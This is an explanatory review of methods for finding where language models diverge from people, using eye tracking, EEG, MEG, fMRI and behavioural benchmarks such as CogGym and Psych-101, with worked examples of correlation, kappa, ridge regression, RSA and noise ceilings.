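# Using human brain and behavioural data to find where language models differ from people

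## What a divergence is and what human recordings can show

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible next word is. Developers train it on very large collections of writing, and the chat assistants in common use are language models that went through further training. Psychologists and neuroscientists have long measured how people read and reason, using tools that range from questionnaires to brain scanners. Some researchers now give a model and a group of people the same sentences or problems and compare the results. In most of the early comparisons, they looked for similarities. In a smaller body of work, researchers look for where models and people differ, and use the human data to work out what kind of difference each one is.

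A difference between a language model and people is a divergence if it recurs with new questions of the same kind and with new participants. Divergences can occur at four levels: accuracy, the pattern of errors, effort over time, and internal representation.

### The four levels

Suppose a person and a model answer the same ten questions about short stories, and each gets seven right. The person misses three questions with so many clauses that it is hard to keep track of who did what. The model misses three others that depend on how objects behave, such as whether a piano will fit through a window. Only four of the ten questions are answered correctly by both. Their average scores are the same, but an item-level comparison, which goes question by question, shows a divergence in the pattern of errors.

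If a model and one person missed different questions on a ten-question test, the difference would mean little, since two people would also miss different questions. Researchers need enough participants to know how much people differ from one another before they can say that a model differs from people.

A person and a model can differ in effort even where their answers agree. On the four questions that both got right, the person might answer two within three seconds and take twelve on the others. A reasoning model is trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers, so researchers can compare the length of those steps with the person's response times. The model may write the most on questions that the person answered quickly. A model that answers directly does roughly the same amount of computation for every word, so researchers often use surprisal instead, which measures how low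 a probability the model gave to the word that actually came.

An internal representation is the list of numbers a model computes for a word, sentence or problem before producing its output. Two systems can give the same answers and still group the material differently internally. In the invented case, the model's numbers might be similar for two stories because both are set in a kitchen, while readers' brain recordings group the stories by whether a character is in distress.

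The levels do not always move together. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) describes an experiment in which Jang and colleagues asked people and several models to rate how acceptable sentences sound, with or without an image beforehand. Without an image, the ratings from OpenAI's GPT-4o had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the human ones, which is very close agreement. With an image, model ratings shrank towards the middle of the scale, with bad sentences scoring higher and good ones lower. Human ratings hardly moved, a difference that the correlation alone would not have shown.

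### How a model turns text into numbers

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting list of numbers for each. It then passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which updates every token's list with information from earlier tokens. Components called attention heads determine which earlier tokens to use. As a result, the list for "bank" differs after "river" and after "savings". The model uses the top layer's list for the latest token to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

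GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 48 layers, each with 1,600 numbers per token, according to *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity*. A single token therefore yields 76,800 numbers, and a researcher who runs the model can save any of them as a noise-free counterpart to a brain recording.

Outputs are easier to picture. In *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-2 a podcast transcript in which a man sets his camera on a tripod and throws down some cookies to entice an animal. GPT-2 assigned "monkeys" a probability of 0.82 as the next word, and it was also the most common guess among the people the researchers asked.

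### What each human measure resolves

The cheapest human data to collect are choices and response times. A choice records only the person's final answer. A response time adds one number per question, but it combines the time spent reading, thinking and pressing the key.

Eye tracking measures how long readers spend on each word. According to *Guiding the Gaze*, adults reading English typically rest their eyes on one spot for 200 to 250 milliseconds and then jump seven to nine letters, with longer and more numerous rests where the text is hard. *OneStop*, a dataset from 360 readers, includes how long the first rest on a word lasted, how long the eyes stayed before leaving it, and how often readers skipped words or jumped back. Researchers can use these measures to identify which word took extra effort, but not what kind of processing was involved.

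Researchers can record brain activity with three methods. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the magnetic fields that the same activity produces. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures brain activity less directly, by tracking blood oxygen levels, which change after neurons have been active. Most of the table's figures for these methods come from Williams and Henson (2018), *Recent advances in functional neuroimaging analysis for cognitive neuroscience*, and from *Connecting Neural Response measurements & Computational Models of language* (2022).

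| Measure | What it registers | Resolution in time | Resolution in space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | The answer | End point only | None |
| Response time | Delay before the answer | One total per question | None |
| Eye tracking | Where the eyes rest, and for how long | Single fixations, about 200–250 ms | A word on the page; nothing about the brain |
| EEG | Electrical activity at the scalp | Milliseconds | Centimetres |
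| MEG | Magnetic fields outside the head | Milliseconds | Millimetres to a few centimetres |
| fMRI | Blood oxygen | About 1 s at best; 3–6 s by another estimate | A few millimetres |

The range for MEG reflects a disagreement among sources. Williams and Henson put its precision at a few centimetres, the 2022 guide puts it at millimetres, and *Cross-species neuroscience* claims that in the cortex MEG can match fMRI. Much of this disagreement probably comes from the inverse problem. As *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within* describes it, different arrangements of active cortex can produce the same pattern outside the head. An analyst has to make assumptions to choose among them, so the precision depends on how good those assumptions are.

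Time resolution matters a great deal for language. In *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) analysed recordings of people who read a chapter of *Harry Potter* at one word every half second. At that pace, three to six seconds of fMRI signal cover six to twelve words. The researchers chose MEG because they wanted to know which individual words a model failed on. fMRI is better for finding which brain regions respond to a whole sentence or problem.

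Electrocorticography (ECoG), which uses electrodes placed directly on the surface of the brain, avoids the trade-off between precision in time and precision in space. But it requires surgery, so researchers depend on patients. Goldstein and colleagues studied nine patients, all with epilepsy, and 1,106 of the 1,339 electrodes were on the left side of the brain.

If a computer can tell from a recording which of two kinds of sentence a person was reading, then the two kinds produce different brain activity. Williams and Henson warn that this does not show that the brain uses the difference for anything, and this limit remains however high the resolution of the recording.

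### From likeness to difference

The best-known finding of similarity between language models and the brain comes from *The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021). The researchers used regression (an encoding model) to predict three existing sets of brain recordings, two from fMRI and one from ECoG, from the internal representations of 43 models. They scored each model against a noise ceiling, the best result any model could reach given how noisy the human data are. GPT-2 XL came close to 100% of the ceiling on two of the sets and reached 32% on the third, in which people listened to stories about five minutes long. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to predict the brain recordings better, with a correlation of 0.44. Schrimpf and colleagues concluded that prediction also shapes language comprehension in the brain. However, the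 ceilings were low on the two sets where GPT-2 XL did well, at correlations of 0.32 and 0.17.

Goldstein and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different method. Fifty people guessed each of the podcast's 5,113 words in turn, and the share who guessed a word correctly correlated at 0.79 with GPT-2's estimate of how predictable it was. In the nine patients, who only listened, brain activity carried information about a word up to 800 milliseconds before they heard it.

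The same study also compares people and GPT-2 word by word. Both were right on 27.6% of the words and both were wrong on 54.7%. Only people were right on 9.2%, and only GPT-2 was right on 8.4%. Overall accuracy was therefore nearly identical, at 36.8% for people and 36.0% for GPT-2, but on more than one word in six, one was right and the other was wrong. Goldstein and colleagues reasonably offered these figures as evidence of similarity. A researcher interested in divergences would start with the words on which the two disagreed, and would first want to know how many of those disagreements were due to chance.

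The 2021 result has since lost much of its support. In *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), including Idan Blank, an author of the original study, reanalysed the same three sets of recordings. Schrimpf and colleagues had allowed sentences from the same passage into both the training and test data for their regression. When Hadidi and colleagues kept neighbouring material on the same side of that split, the link between how well a model predicts the next word and how well it predicts brain recordings disappeared among models that take context into account. On each of the three sets, simple baselines built from word position, word rate and, for one set, word meanings without context accounted for over 80% of what GPT-2 XL explained. Hadidi and colleagues do not apply their conclusion to the whole field, and they note that studies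 with longer stories and more data often do find the link.

Even a sound match supports only limited conclusions. Tosato, Notsawo and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, point out that networks with quite different designs all produce representations that correlate with brain activity, so the correlation cannot show that a model and a brain go through the same steps. Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistics and human brain*, accept successful prediction as evidence that a model captures dimensions relevant to language, but want behavioural, temporal and causal evidence for any stronger claim.

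Differences are useful partly because a match is compatible with many explanations, whereas a reliable mismatch on the same material means that the model is wrong or incomplete somewhere as an account of what people do. However, a noisy recording or a badly worded task can produce an apparent mismatch where none exists. Each method can also detect only some mismatches. Zhou and colleagues used a regression that predicts the MEG signal from the model, so it can identify information that is in the signal and missing from the model, but not the reverse.

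### The working sequence

Researchers find a candidate task, isolate the difference, measure it in people and in the model, and then trace it inside the model. In the invented case, the three questions about objects are the candidate task. To isolate the difference, a researcher would write pairs of questions matched in length, vocabulary and grammar, with only one in each pair requiring physical knowledge. Many people and the model would then answer both kinds of question, perhaps with eye tracking or a brain scanner recording the people. If the gap remains, the researcher would trace it inside the model, for instance by switching off one part (ablation) and checking whether the gap grows or shrinks.

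Studies enter the sequence at different points. Zhou and colleagues began with brain recordings and only afterwards ran a behavioural check.

The tracing step can overturn the interpretation of the earlier steps. *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* (Toneva, 2026) describes a case in which language models trained only on written text predicted activity in the auditory cortex, the part of the brain that handles sound. This looked like a deep similarity, but words with more letters usually have more speech sounds too, and Toneva's group suspected that this correlation explained the whole result. When they located the information about word length inside the model and perturbed it, the model could no longer predict activity in the auditory cortex.

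Toneva also works on "brain-tuning", which is easy to confuse with the study of divergences. Brain-tuning means training a model further on brain recordings so that its representations come to resemble the brain's. *Fine-tuning language encoding models on slow fMRI improves prediction for fast ECoG* (2026) does this with fMRI data to better predict electrode recordings. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) lists fine-tuning on brain data among several ways neuroscience might make AI safer. All of this work aims to make models more brain-like or more useful, and treats a smaller gap as progress, whereas the study of divergences aims to explain the gap. Researchers studying divergences sometimes train models too, but they do so to test an explanation. For example, if training on physical knowledge closes the gap, a lack of physical knowledge becomes a more plausible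 cause.

### Why the models are often old

Comparing internal representations requires the values computed in the model's layers. A company that offers a model only through a chat window or a programming interface provides text, and sometimes word probabilities, but not these values. Most brain comparisons therefore use open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for others to run. The sentence-rating experiment is a small example of this limit. Jang and colleagues obtained ratings from both GPT-4o and open models, but Lappin reports correlations based on sentence probabilities only for the open ones.

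GPT-2 is popular for reasons besides access. Schrimpf and colleagues found that it had the best scores of the models they tested, and they considered it the most cognitively plausible because it processes text only forwards. Zhou and colleagues then chose GPT-2 XL so that their results would be comparable with earlier ones, and each study that does this gives the next team the same reason to use GPT-2. Zhou and colleagues also repeated part of their analysis on Llama-2 7B, a later model from Meta, and Hadidi and colleagues added the Llama-3.2 family, but these are still small or mid-sized models.

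A divergence found in an old model may be absent from a newer one. Lappin recounts an example from grammar, in which Lakretz and colleagues tested variants of two early models, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, on sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are for his car". The verb "holds" has to agree with "man". The models scored below chance, and people generally do better. Lampinen later tested two versions of a larger model, Chinchilla, after giving them a couple of example sentences, and even the smaller version did at least as well as people. Lampinen had used a different model and added examples, so it is hard to say which change closed the gap. Lampinen's own point was that human participants in the earlier experiments had received instructions and the models had not.

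Outside researchers can establish where the strongest closed systems diverge from people in accuracy and in errors, and to some extent in effort, if the company discloses how long the intermediate steps were. They cannot directly compare the internal representations of those systems with brain recordings. Finding a difference in several open models of different sizes and release dates gives some reason to expect it in a closed one, but this is an extrapolation.

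## How agreement between a model and people is scored

To show with a score that a model differs from people, a researcher has to know what score chance and noise alone would produce. Chance and noise affect even the simplest scores, which compare the model's answers with people's.

### Scoring answers

Item-level correlation needs two numbers for each question: the share of people who got it right, and the model's success rate, which researchers estimate from repeated runs or from the probability the model assigns to the right answer. With h for the human number, m for the model's, and h̄ and m̄ for the averages over all questions, the Pearson correlation is

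r = Σ(h − h̄)(m − m̄) / √[Σ(h − h̄)² × Σ(m − m̄)²]

Suppose that on five questions, 90%, 80%, 60%, 40% and 30% of people answer correctly, and the model is correct on 70%, 90%, 50%, 60% and 30% of its runs. Both average 60%, and the correlation (r) between the two sets of scores is 0.79. The widest gaps, 20 points each, are on the first and fourth questions, so a researcher looking for differences would start there.

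The correlation ignores scale, so if the model's success rates all fell by half, r would still be 0.79. It can also arise because some other factor affects people and the model separately. For example, a longer problem takes people more time to read and may also lead a model to write more, however they solve it. De Varda and colleagues found that the number of tokens reasoning models wrote predicted human response times across seven tasks, and concluded that the models align with human reasoning. Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, object that a correlation cannot establish the causal link this conclusion assumes.

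If each system gives one right or wrong answer per question, researchers can measure error consistency, meaning how often two systems are right and wrong on the same questions, beyond what chance would produce. *Beyond accuracy* (2020), a comparison of image-recognition networks with people, uses Cohen's kappa for this. Two systems with accuracies p and q and unrelated errors would agree on a share pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) of the questions. Kappa compares the observed agreement with that figure:

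κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

A kappa of 1 means two systems fail on exactly the same questions, and 0 means they agree as often as chance predicts. Two systems that are each right on 80% of the questions, but never wrong on the same one, agree on 60%. If their errors were unrelated, they would agree on 68% (0.64 + 0.04), so kappa is (0.60 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = −0.25.

In the podcast study by Goldstein and colleagues, people and GPT-2 were both right or both wrong on 82.3% of the words. Their accuracies alone would produce 53.7% agreement, so kappa is about 0.62. They therefore disagreed far less often than two unrelated guessers with the same accuracies would.

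Fatigue can inflate kappa. If all participants see the questions in the same order, they will make more errors on the last ones as they tire, and their errors will look consistent. *Beyond accuracy* therefore recommends shuffling the order for each participant. Unequal accuracy limits how high kappa can go, and is harder to fix. If one system is right 95% of the time and another 60%, they can agree on at most 65% of the questions, against 59% expected by chance, so kappa cannot exceed 0.15 even if the better system fails only where the weaker one does. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) attributes part of the low consistency between people and image models in earlier work to such accuracy differences, and the very high consistency between pairs of models to shared biases. For example, two systems that both lean towards "yes"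 will both fail on the questions where the answer is "no", even if they have nothing else in common.

### Predicting a brain recording

Researchers usually fit a separate encoding model for each electrode or fMRI voxel (a small block of brain tissue). They first have to match the language model's output to the brain recordings in time. A single scan may cover a whole sentence, while a language model produces one list of numbers per token, so researchers can keep the last token's list, average the lists or add them up. On one fMRI dataset, Hadidi and colleagues compared models that read only forwards with models that also use later words. The forward-only model scored significantly higher in 51.1% of the pairings when they kept the last token's list, but in fewer than 10% when they averaged or added up the lists.

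The next step is to find a set of weights, w, that turns the model's numbers, X, into the voxel's responses, y. One layer of GPT-2 XL supplies 1,600 numbers per sentence, and the larger of the two experiments in this dataset has only 384 sentences. With more numbers than sentences, ordinary regression can fit the training data exactly, noise included. Ridge regression discourages this by adding a penalty for large weights. It minimises

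‖y − Xw‖² + λ‖w‖²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Researchers choose λ on one portion of the data and compute the score on held-out data, which they used neither to fit the weights nor to choose λ. Kauf and colleagues, in *Lexical semantic content, not syntactic structure, is the main contributor*, used ordinary regression but the same principle. They fitted it on 80% of the sentences, predicted the other 20%, correlated the predictions with the real responses, and repeated this five times with a different fifth held out.

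Suppose a voxel's responses to four held-out sentences are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the regression predicts 2, 2, 3 and 3. The correlation is 0.89. Some researchers prefer the share of variance explained:

R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error of always guessing the training average)

If the training average is 2.5, the squared error is 2 for the model's predictions and 5 for the average, so R² is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. The predictions rise with the responses but over too narrow a range, which lowers only R².

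The residual is the actual response minus the predicted one, here −1, 0, 0 and 1. A single residual means little, but if the fourth sentence leaves a positive residual again in new repetitions and in other people, the brain signal contains information about that sentence that the regression could not extract from the model. Zhou and colleagues searched MEG residuals for such patterns.

### Comparing which items are alike

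Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares a model with the brain without fitting a regression. For every pair of items, a researcher computes how different the brain's responses to them are, often as one minus the correlation between the two activity patterns. These values fill a table called a dissimilarity matrix, with a row and a column for each item. The researcher then builds a second matrix from the model's internal representations and checks whether the pairs rank in the same order of dissimilarity in both.

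This example uses four invented sentences: (A) "The nurse thanked the pilot", (B) "The pilot thanked the nurse", (C) "The nurse praised the pilot" and (D) "The storm flooded the road". They form six pairs, which the table ranks from most alike (1) to least alike (6).

| Pair | Rank in the human data | Rank in the model |
|---|---|---|
| A and C | 1 | 2 |
| A and B | 2 | 1 |
| B and C | 3 | 3 |
| A and D | 4 | 4 |
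| B and D | 5 | 6 |
| C and D | 6 | 5 |

The Spearman rank correlation is 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)], where d is the difference between a pair's two ranks and n is the number of pairs. Four of the six pairs differ by one rank, so Σd² is 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/210, or 0.886.

That score is high even though the human data put the two sentences with the same roles closest together, while the model does so for the two that swap who thanked whom. Researchers have tested this contrast with fMRI, using purpose-built material. A score averaged over all kinds of sentences would probably not reveal this difference.

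RSA and encoding models can also give different results on the same data. An encoding model can put a large weight on a few useful numbers and almost none on the rest. Basic RSA uses all the numbers without reweighting them, so a few that vary a great deal can dominate the result. According to *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025), the field has little consensus on the correct method.

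### The noise ceiling

If a person reads the same sentence twice in a scanner, the two recordings will differ. No model can predict that variation, since the sentence has not changed. To estimate how much of a recording is repeatable, researchers often average half of the repetitions, average the other half, and correlate the two. They can then correct the raw score:

corrected r = r / √(reliability of the recording × reliability of the model)

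A language model run twice on the same text normally produces the same internal representation, so its reliability is 1. Suppose a model reaches a raw correlation of 0.3 on two datasets. In the first, the recordings have a reliability of 0.81, so the ceiling is 0.9 and the corrected score is 0.33, which suggests that the model is missing something. In the second, the recordings have a reliability of 0.09, so the ceiling is 0.3. The model has reached that ceiling, so this result doesn't suggest that it is missing anything.

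Real fMRI scores are often even lower. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-2 XL explained 3.2% of the variance in one experiment with short passages and 3.7% in another. Treating the other 96% as divergence would be a mistake, because the ceilings are low too. Schrimpf and colleagues reported ceilings for GPT-2 XL's two best datasets, and the higher one, a correlation of 0.32, corresponds to only about 10% of the variance.

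Noise can also be mistaken for a specific difference between a model and people. If recordings are noisier for one type of sentence than for another, perhaps because those sentences came at the end of a long session, the model will score lower on that type even if it matches people equally well on both. Researchers comparing two types of sentence therefore need a separate ceiling for each. Dividing by a very low ceiling is risky, because a small error in estimating the ceiling greatly changes the corrected score. Many researchers discard the noisiest data first. Merlin and Toneva (2022), in *Language models and brains align due to more than next-word prediction*, kept only voxels with an estimated ceiling above 0.05 when they compared individual language regions.

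Repeated measurements of one person give one kind of ceiling. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) argues for a ceiling based on how much individuals vary. A model meets this standard if its internal activity matches a brain's at least as closely as one brain's matches another's.

### What the direction of prediction can reveal

The residual of an encoding model can reveal only information that is in the brain signal but missing from the language model. Suppose a language model represents both the meaning of a sentence and the number of commas in it, and a voxel responds only to meaning. The regression will give the comma count a weight near zero, so including it will hardly change the score. To detect extra information in the language model, such as the comma count, a researcher has to predict the model's representation from the brain signal.

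Muzellec and Kar (2025) did this in *Reverse Predictivity*, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in March 2026. The study used vision models, not language models, and neurons from macaque monkeys. The researchers used 1,320 natural or naturalistic images of ten objects, including a bear, a chair and a face, against varied backgrounds, plus 300 images of the same objects in other styles, such as outlines and drawings (York University, *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence*, 2026). *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (2025), an earlier conference abstract, reports recordings from 288 sites in the inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects, in two macaques. Eighty people also did the object discrimination tasks.

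In the usual direction, which predicts neurons from models, the best models explained about 50% of the variance in the neurons' responses. In the reverse direction, many of the models' units (the single numbers inside the network) could not be predicted from the neurons. The method could have been at fault, since a few hundred sites are a tiny sample of a brain region. Muzellec and Kar therefore predicted each monkey's neurons from the other's, which worked about equally well both ways. This makes it much less likely that regression from neurons fails in general. However, neurons outside the sample could still carry the missing information, or the brain could hold it in a form that a linear regression cannot read.

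The model units that the neurons predicted were also better at predicting which images people and monkeys found hard, so the mismatch matters for behaviour. Exame's *A IA pode enxergar o mundo de um jeito diferente do cérebro* (2026) adds that larger models were better at predicting neurons, but their own units were harder to predict from neurons. A researcher who used only the usual score, which measures how well a model predicts neurons, would have concluded that the larger models were more like the brain.

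In a follow-up, *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026) trained one type of vision model with an added penalty that made its internal representations vary along fewer dimensions. The reverse score rose from 12% to 29%. The combined score, which is the harmonic mean of the two directions, rose from about 20% to 31%, which implies that the usual score fell from about 60% to roughly 33%. The researchers describe this loss as modest. The reverse score evidently depends a good deal on how many dimensions a model spreads its information over, as well as on what that information is.

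A similar test of language models would need a lot of data. Kostousov and colleagues used recordings in which each image appeared 50 times, but participants in the passage-reading dataset saw each sentence three times.

### High scores from simple features

A model can score well on held-out data for trivial reasons. Feghhi and colleagues, in a preprint, and later Hadidi and colleagues (largely the same team) showed how simple features could reproduce most of GPT-2 XL's success on the three Schrimpf datasets.

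Feghhi and colleagues' most extreme baseline contains no words. It assigns similar numbers to sentences that are close together in the same passage, and unrelated numbers to sentences from different passages. Brain recordings made close together in time tend to be alike, partly for reasons unconnected with the text. So if the training data include the sentences on either side of a test sentence, a regression can score well using only which passage the sentence came from. With data split in this leaky way, the baseline scored higher than GPT-2 XL in both passage experiments. The researchers calculated that it accounted for 81.5% of what GPT-2 XL explained in one and 62.7% in the other.

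To get these percentages, they fitted the simple features alone, then the simple features together with the language model, and checked how much the language model added:

share accounted for = 1 − (R² of both − R² of simple features) / (R² of language model alone)

For example, if the simple features reach 0.08, the language model 0.10 and both together 0.11, the simple features account for 70% of the language model's success.

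Keeping whole passages out of the training data (the clean split) reduces the wordless baseline's score to zero. It also changes which layers of GPT-2 XL score as most similar to the brain, from the early and late layers under the leaky split to the middle layers under the clean one. The layer scores from the two splits had a correlation of −0.93 in one experiment and −0.76 in the other. Anyone who used the leaky split to choose which layers to examine for a divergence would have chosen the wrong ones.

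The clean split does not remove every confound. Feghhi and colleagues added simple features to a set step by step and calculated how much of the variance explained by GPT-2 XL the set accounted for at each step.

| Features | First experiment (384 sentences) | Second experiment (243 sentences) |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the passage and sentence length | 39.1% | 60.7% |
| The same, plus word meanings without context | 81.2% | 90.1% |
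| The same, plus the sense of each word | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| The same, plus sentence structure | 89.9% | 97.8% |

An untrained GPT-2 XL, with random parameters, also predicts these recordings better than chance, but sentence position and length accounted for 98.4% of its success in the first experiment and all of it in the second. Some researchers had taken this success as a sign that the architecture itself is brain-like. GPT-2 adds a position-specific list of numbers to every token, so even a random network has similar values for sentences in the same place. A step in its first layer also pushes the average value above zero, so longer sentences get larger totals when researchers add up the lists for all the tokens.

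In the ECoG dataset, where people read single sentences, word position alone accounted for 81.6% of the trained model's success. Hadidi and colleagues credit Antonello and colleagues, including Alexander Huth, with first noticing the problem in story data. Antonello's group found position signals in the first 100 seconds of the fMRI recordings and left those seconds out of their test data.

In the ECoG data, activity at many electrodes rises from word to word, and the researchers who collected the data linked this rise to readers building up the meaning of the sentence. Subtracting word position could therefore remove real language processing. Hadidi and colleagues accept this, and they also think their wordless baseline probably picks up some linguistic content, since sentences in the same passage share a topic. They found the leaky split in only one of the 28 studies they reviewed that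 used other datasets.

The same features can produce false divergences. If a voxel responds to word rate (words per second) and the chosen layer represents it poorly, fast passages will leave large residuals that would look like a failure of language understanding in the model. Adding position, length and word rate to the regression before examining the residual guards against this, but may also remove some effects of real language processing.

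### What survives the controls

Merlin and Toneva's study partly answers these critiques, though it predates them and controls for different things. Merlin and Toneva asked whether GPT-2 predicts brain activity only because it represents individual words and is good at guessing the next one. They compared three small versions of GPT-2 with fMRI recordings of eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter*.

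First, they shuffled the words within each 20-word stretch given to the model and measured how far its brain score fell. Both versions contain the same words, so information about single words cannot explain the fall. The number of words and their place in the chapter are also the same, which should cancel much of the effect of length and position. But shuffling makes the next word harder to guess, so worse prediction could still explain the fall.

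Merlin and Toneva therefore took a second copy of the model, trained it further on other parts of the chapter, and shuffled its input as well. They stopped the extra training when shuffling hurt this copy's next-word prediction about as much as it hurt the original's. If shuffling lowers the original's brain score by 0.02 and the further-trained copy's by 0.03, the extra 0.01 should come from something other than single words or next-word prediction. They found an extra drop in two language regions, the inferior frontal gyrus and the angular gyrus, in all three models. They suggest it reflects how words combine, which is what distinguishes "Harry throws the broom" from "The broom throws Harry".

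The evidence is weak. Merlin and Toneva write that statistical significance was hard to reach with eight people who varied so much. The subtraction also assumes that brain scores rise linearly with next-word prediction performance, and the correlation between the two in their data was 0.61. The effect was smaller in the larger models, possibly because they learned less from a single chapter.

*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) describes encoding models that predicted fMRI activity in people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French. Surprisal did not follow the rise and fall of brain scores across the language models' layers, although it should have if shared next-word prediction were the main reason for the match. The study concludes that alignment is robust across languages and model types but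 is less informative than researchers had assumed about whether brains and models compute in the same way.

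## Finding candidate tasks from human behaviour

To study a divergence, a researcher first needs a task likely to contain one. Some researchers run models through many existing psychology experiments and look for the worst matches. Others construct material on which models are bound to disagree, or start from something that people do easily and models do badly. Researchers can also search brain recordings for words that a model fails to predict, but behavioural data are much cheaper to collect.

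### Running models through many experiments

*COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) assembles 258 experiments from 100 published papers. Of these, 91 use text, 82 images and 85 video. Most concern everyday reasoning, such as judging who is to blame for an accident, what another person knows, or where a moving object will go. For each experiment, an AI agent drafts a standard file with the instructions, material and response options, and a researcher checks it against the original. The file generates a web page for human participants and a prompt for a model, so people and models receive closely matched versions.

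The researchers tested 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026, asking each model every question ten times. They averaged the answers to each question, separately for people and for each model, and squared the Pearson correlation between the two sets of averages. They call this R², but because it is based on a correlation, it is unaffected by scale, unlike the R² used for encoding models.

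The researchers estimated the noise ceiling by splitting each experiment's participants into random halves and correlating the halves' averages. An average over half the participants is noisier than one over all of them, so the researchers adjusted each correlation, r, with the Spearman–Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r). For example, a correlation of 0.90 between halves becomes 0.95, an R² of 0.90.

| R² with the human averages | Text | Images | Video |
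|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Average of all models tested | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, only experiments with enough individual human data | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| People against people | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

The human figures come only from experiments with enough individual data, so the like-for-like comparison on video is 0.23 for Gemini against 0.92 for people. Gemini's other video score, 0.43, is hard to reconcile with the 0.23. The experiments with enough individual data include 62 of the 85 video experiments, so if the 0.43 covers all 85, the other 23 would have to average about 0.97, which is higher than people's agreement with one another. The 0.23 fits better with the researchers' observation that most video experiments fall between 0 and 0.3.

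Gemini scored lowest on physical reasoning, averaging 0.33 on images and 0.24 on video. These low scores may not be due to poor reasoning, because a model can also fail by misperceiving a video or losing track of a long input. Topic is also a poor guide to which experiments to study, because scores varied widely within topics and even within single papers.

A low score can also come from unreliable human data or a mistake in converting the experiment. Wu and colleagues therefore repeated 15 experiments with 521 new participants. The new averages matched the original ones with a mean R² of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Gemini. In three of the 15, Gemini was closer to the original participants than the new participants were, so those three show no divergence. The best candidates are two video experiments in which the new participants scored 0.92 and 0.82 and Gemini scored 0.21 and 0.15.

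Single questions can be just as useful. In one, participants saw an object covered by a cloth and had to say which of two uncovered objects it was. Of 29 people, 97% correctly chose a bicycle. Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose a table in every run, and Gemini's explanation was that the cloth outlined a flat surface with four legs. In another, Fred says his new laptop cost $51, and participants rated the probability of ten possible prices. People put only about 19% on $51 and spread most of the rest over prices such as $500 and $1,000. Gemini put 100% on $51 every time. The researchers chose these examples because they were extreme, so the examples do not show how often such failures occur.

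There is little evidence that the models differ from people because they reason better. In the eleven experiments from the papers that had accuracy figures, people averaged 79% and Gemini 73%, which is not a significant difference. Eleven is a small number, but many of the other questions, such as how much blame someone deserves, have no correct answer, so a model can't be more accurate than people on them.

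Comparing averages also misses differences in spread. When the researchers asked each model the same question repeatedly, GPT-5.2's answers varied 72% as much as people's, Gemini's 38% and Claude Opus's 10%. Repeated runs of a model are therefore a poor substitute for a sample of participants, which is unsurprising because one model is being compared with a group of different people.

### How far an untuned model is from human choices

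CogGym does not yet include experiments where participants' earlier answers affect what they see next. Many learning experiments work this way, and they make up much of Psych-101, a dataset of 160 experiments from *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025). Psych-101 contains more than 10 million choices by 60,092 people, recorded as text. The researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on these data to predict each person's next choice from the session so far, and called the resulting model Centaur.

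The untuned Llama is the more interesting of the two models for finding divergences. Centaur is useful for comparison, because where it predicts people's choices much better than Llama does, those choices contain a regularity that Llama missed.

The measure is the negative log-likelihood, −ln(p), where p is the probability the model assigned to the choice the person made. Lower is better, and guessing at random between two options gives 0.69. Llama averaged 0.58 and Centaur 0.44, which correspond to typical probabilities of 56% and 64%. Cognitive models, small sets of equations that psychologists write for particular tasks, averaged 0.56.

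The results behind these averages vary widely between tasks. The figures below come from the earlier preprint, *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024), except for the guessing column, which is calculated from the number of options.

| Task | Random guessing | Untuned Llama | Cognitive model | Centaur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller reward soon or larger reward later | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
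| Odd one out of three objects | 1.10 | 1.14 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Horizon task (two options with uncertain rewards) | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Gardening task (plant a tree or reject it) | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.38 |
| Weather prediction | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.55 |

On the first two tasks, the untuned Llama did worse than random guessing. Either it favoured options that people rejected, or it put some of its probability on text that was not an allowed answer. A researcher would have to rule out the second explanation, which is only about format, before treating these tasks as candidates. On weather prediction, further training hardly helped, so there is little sign of a gap to study.

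The untuned Llama also predicted people's behaviour better than the cognitive model did on 24 of the 32 tasks for which the preprint lists both. However, some of the cognitive models are weak, and the one for the gardening task did worse than random guessing.

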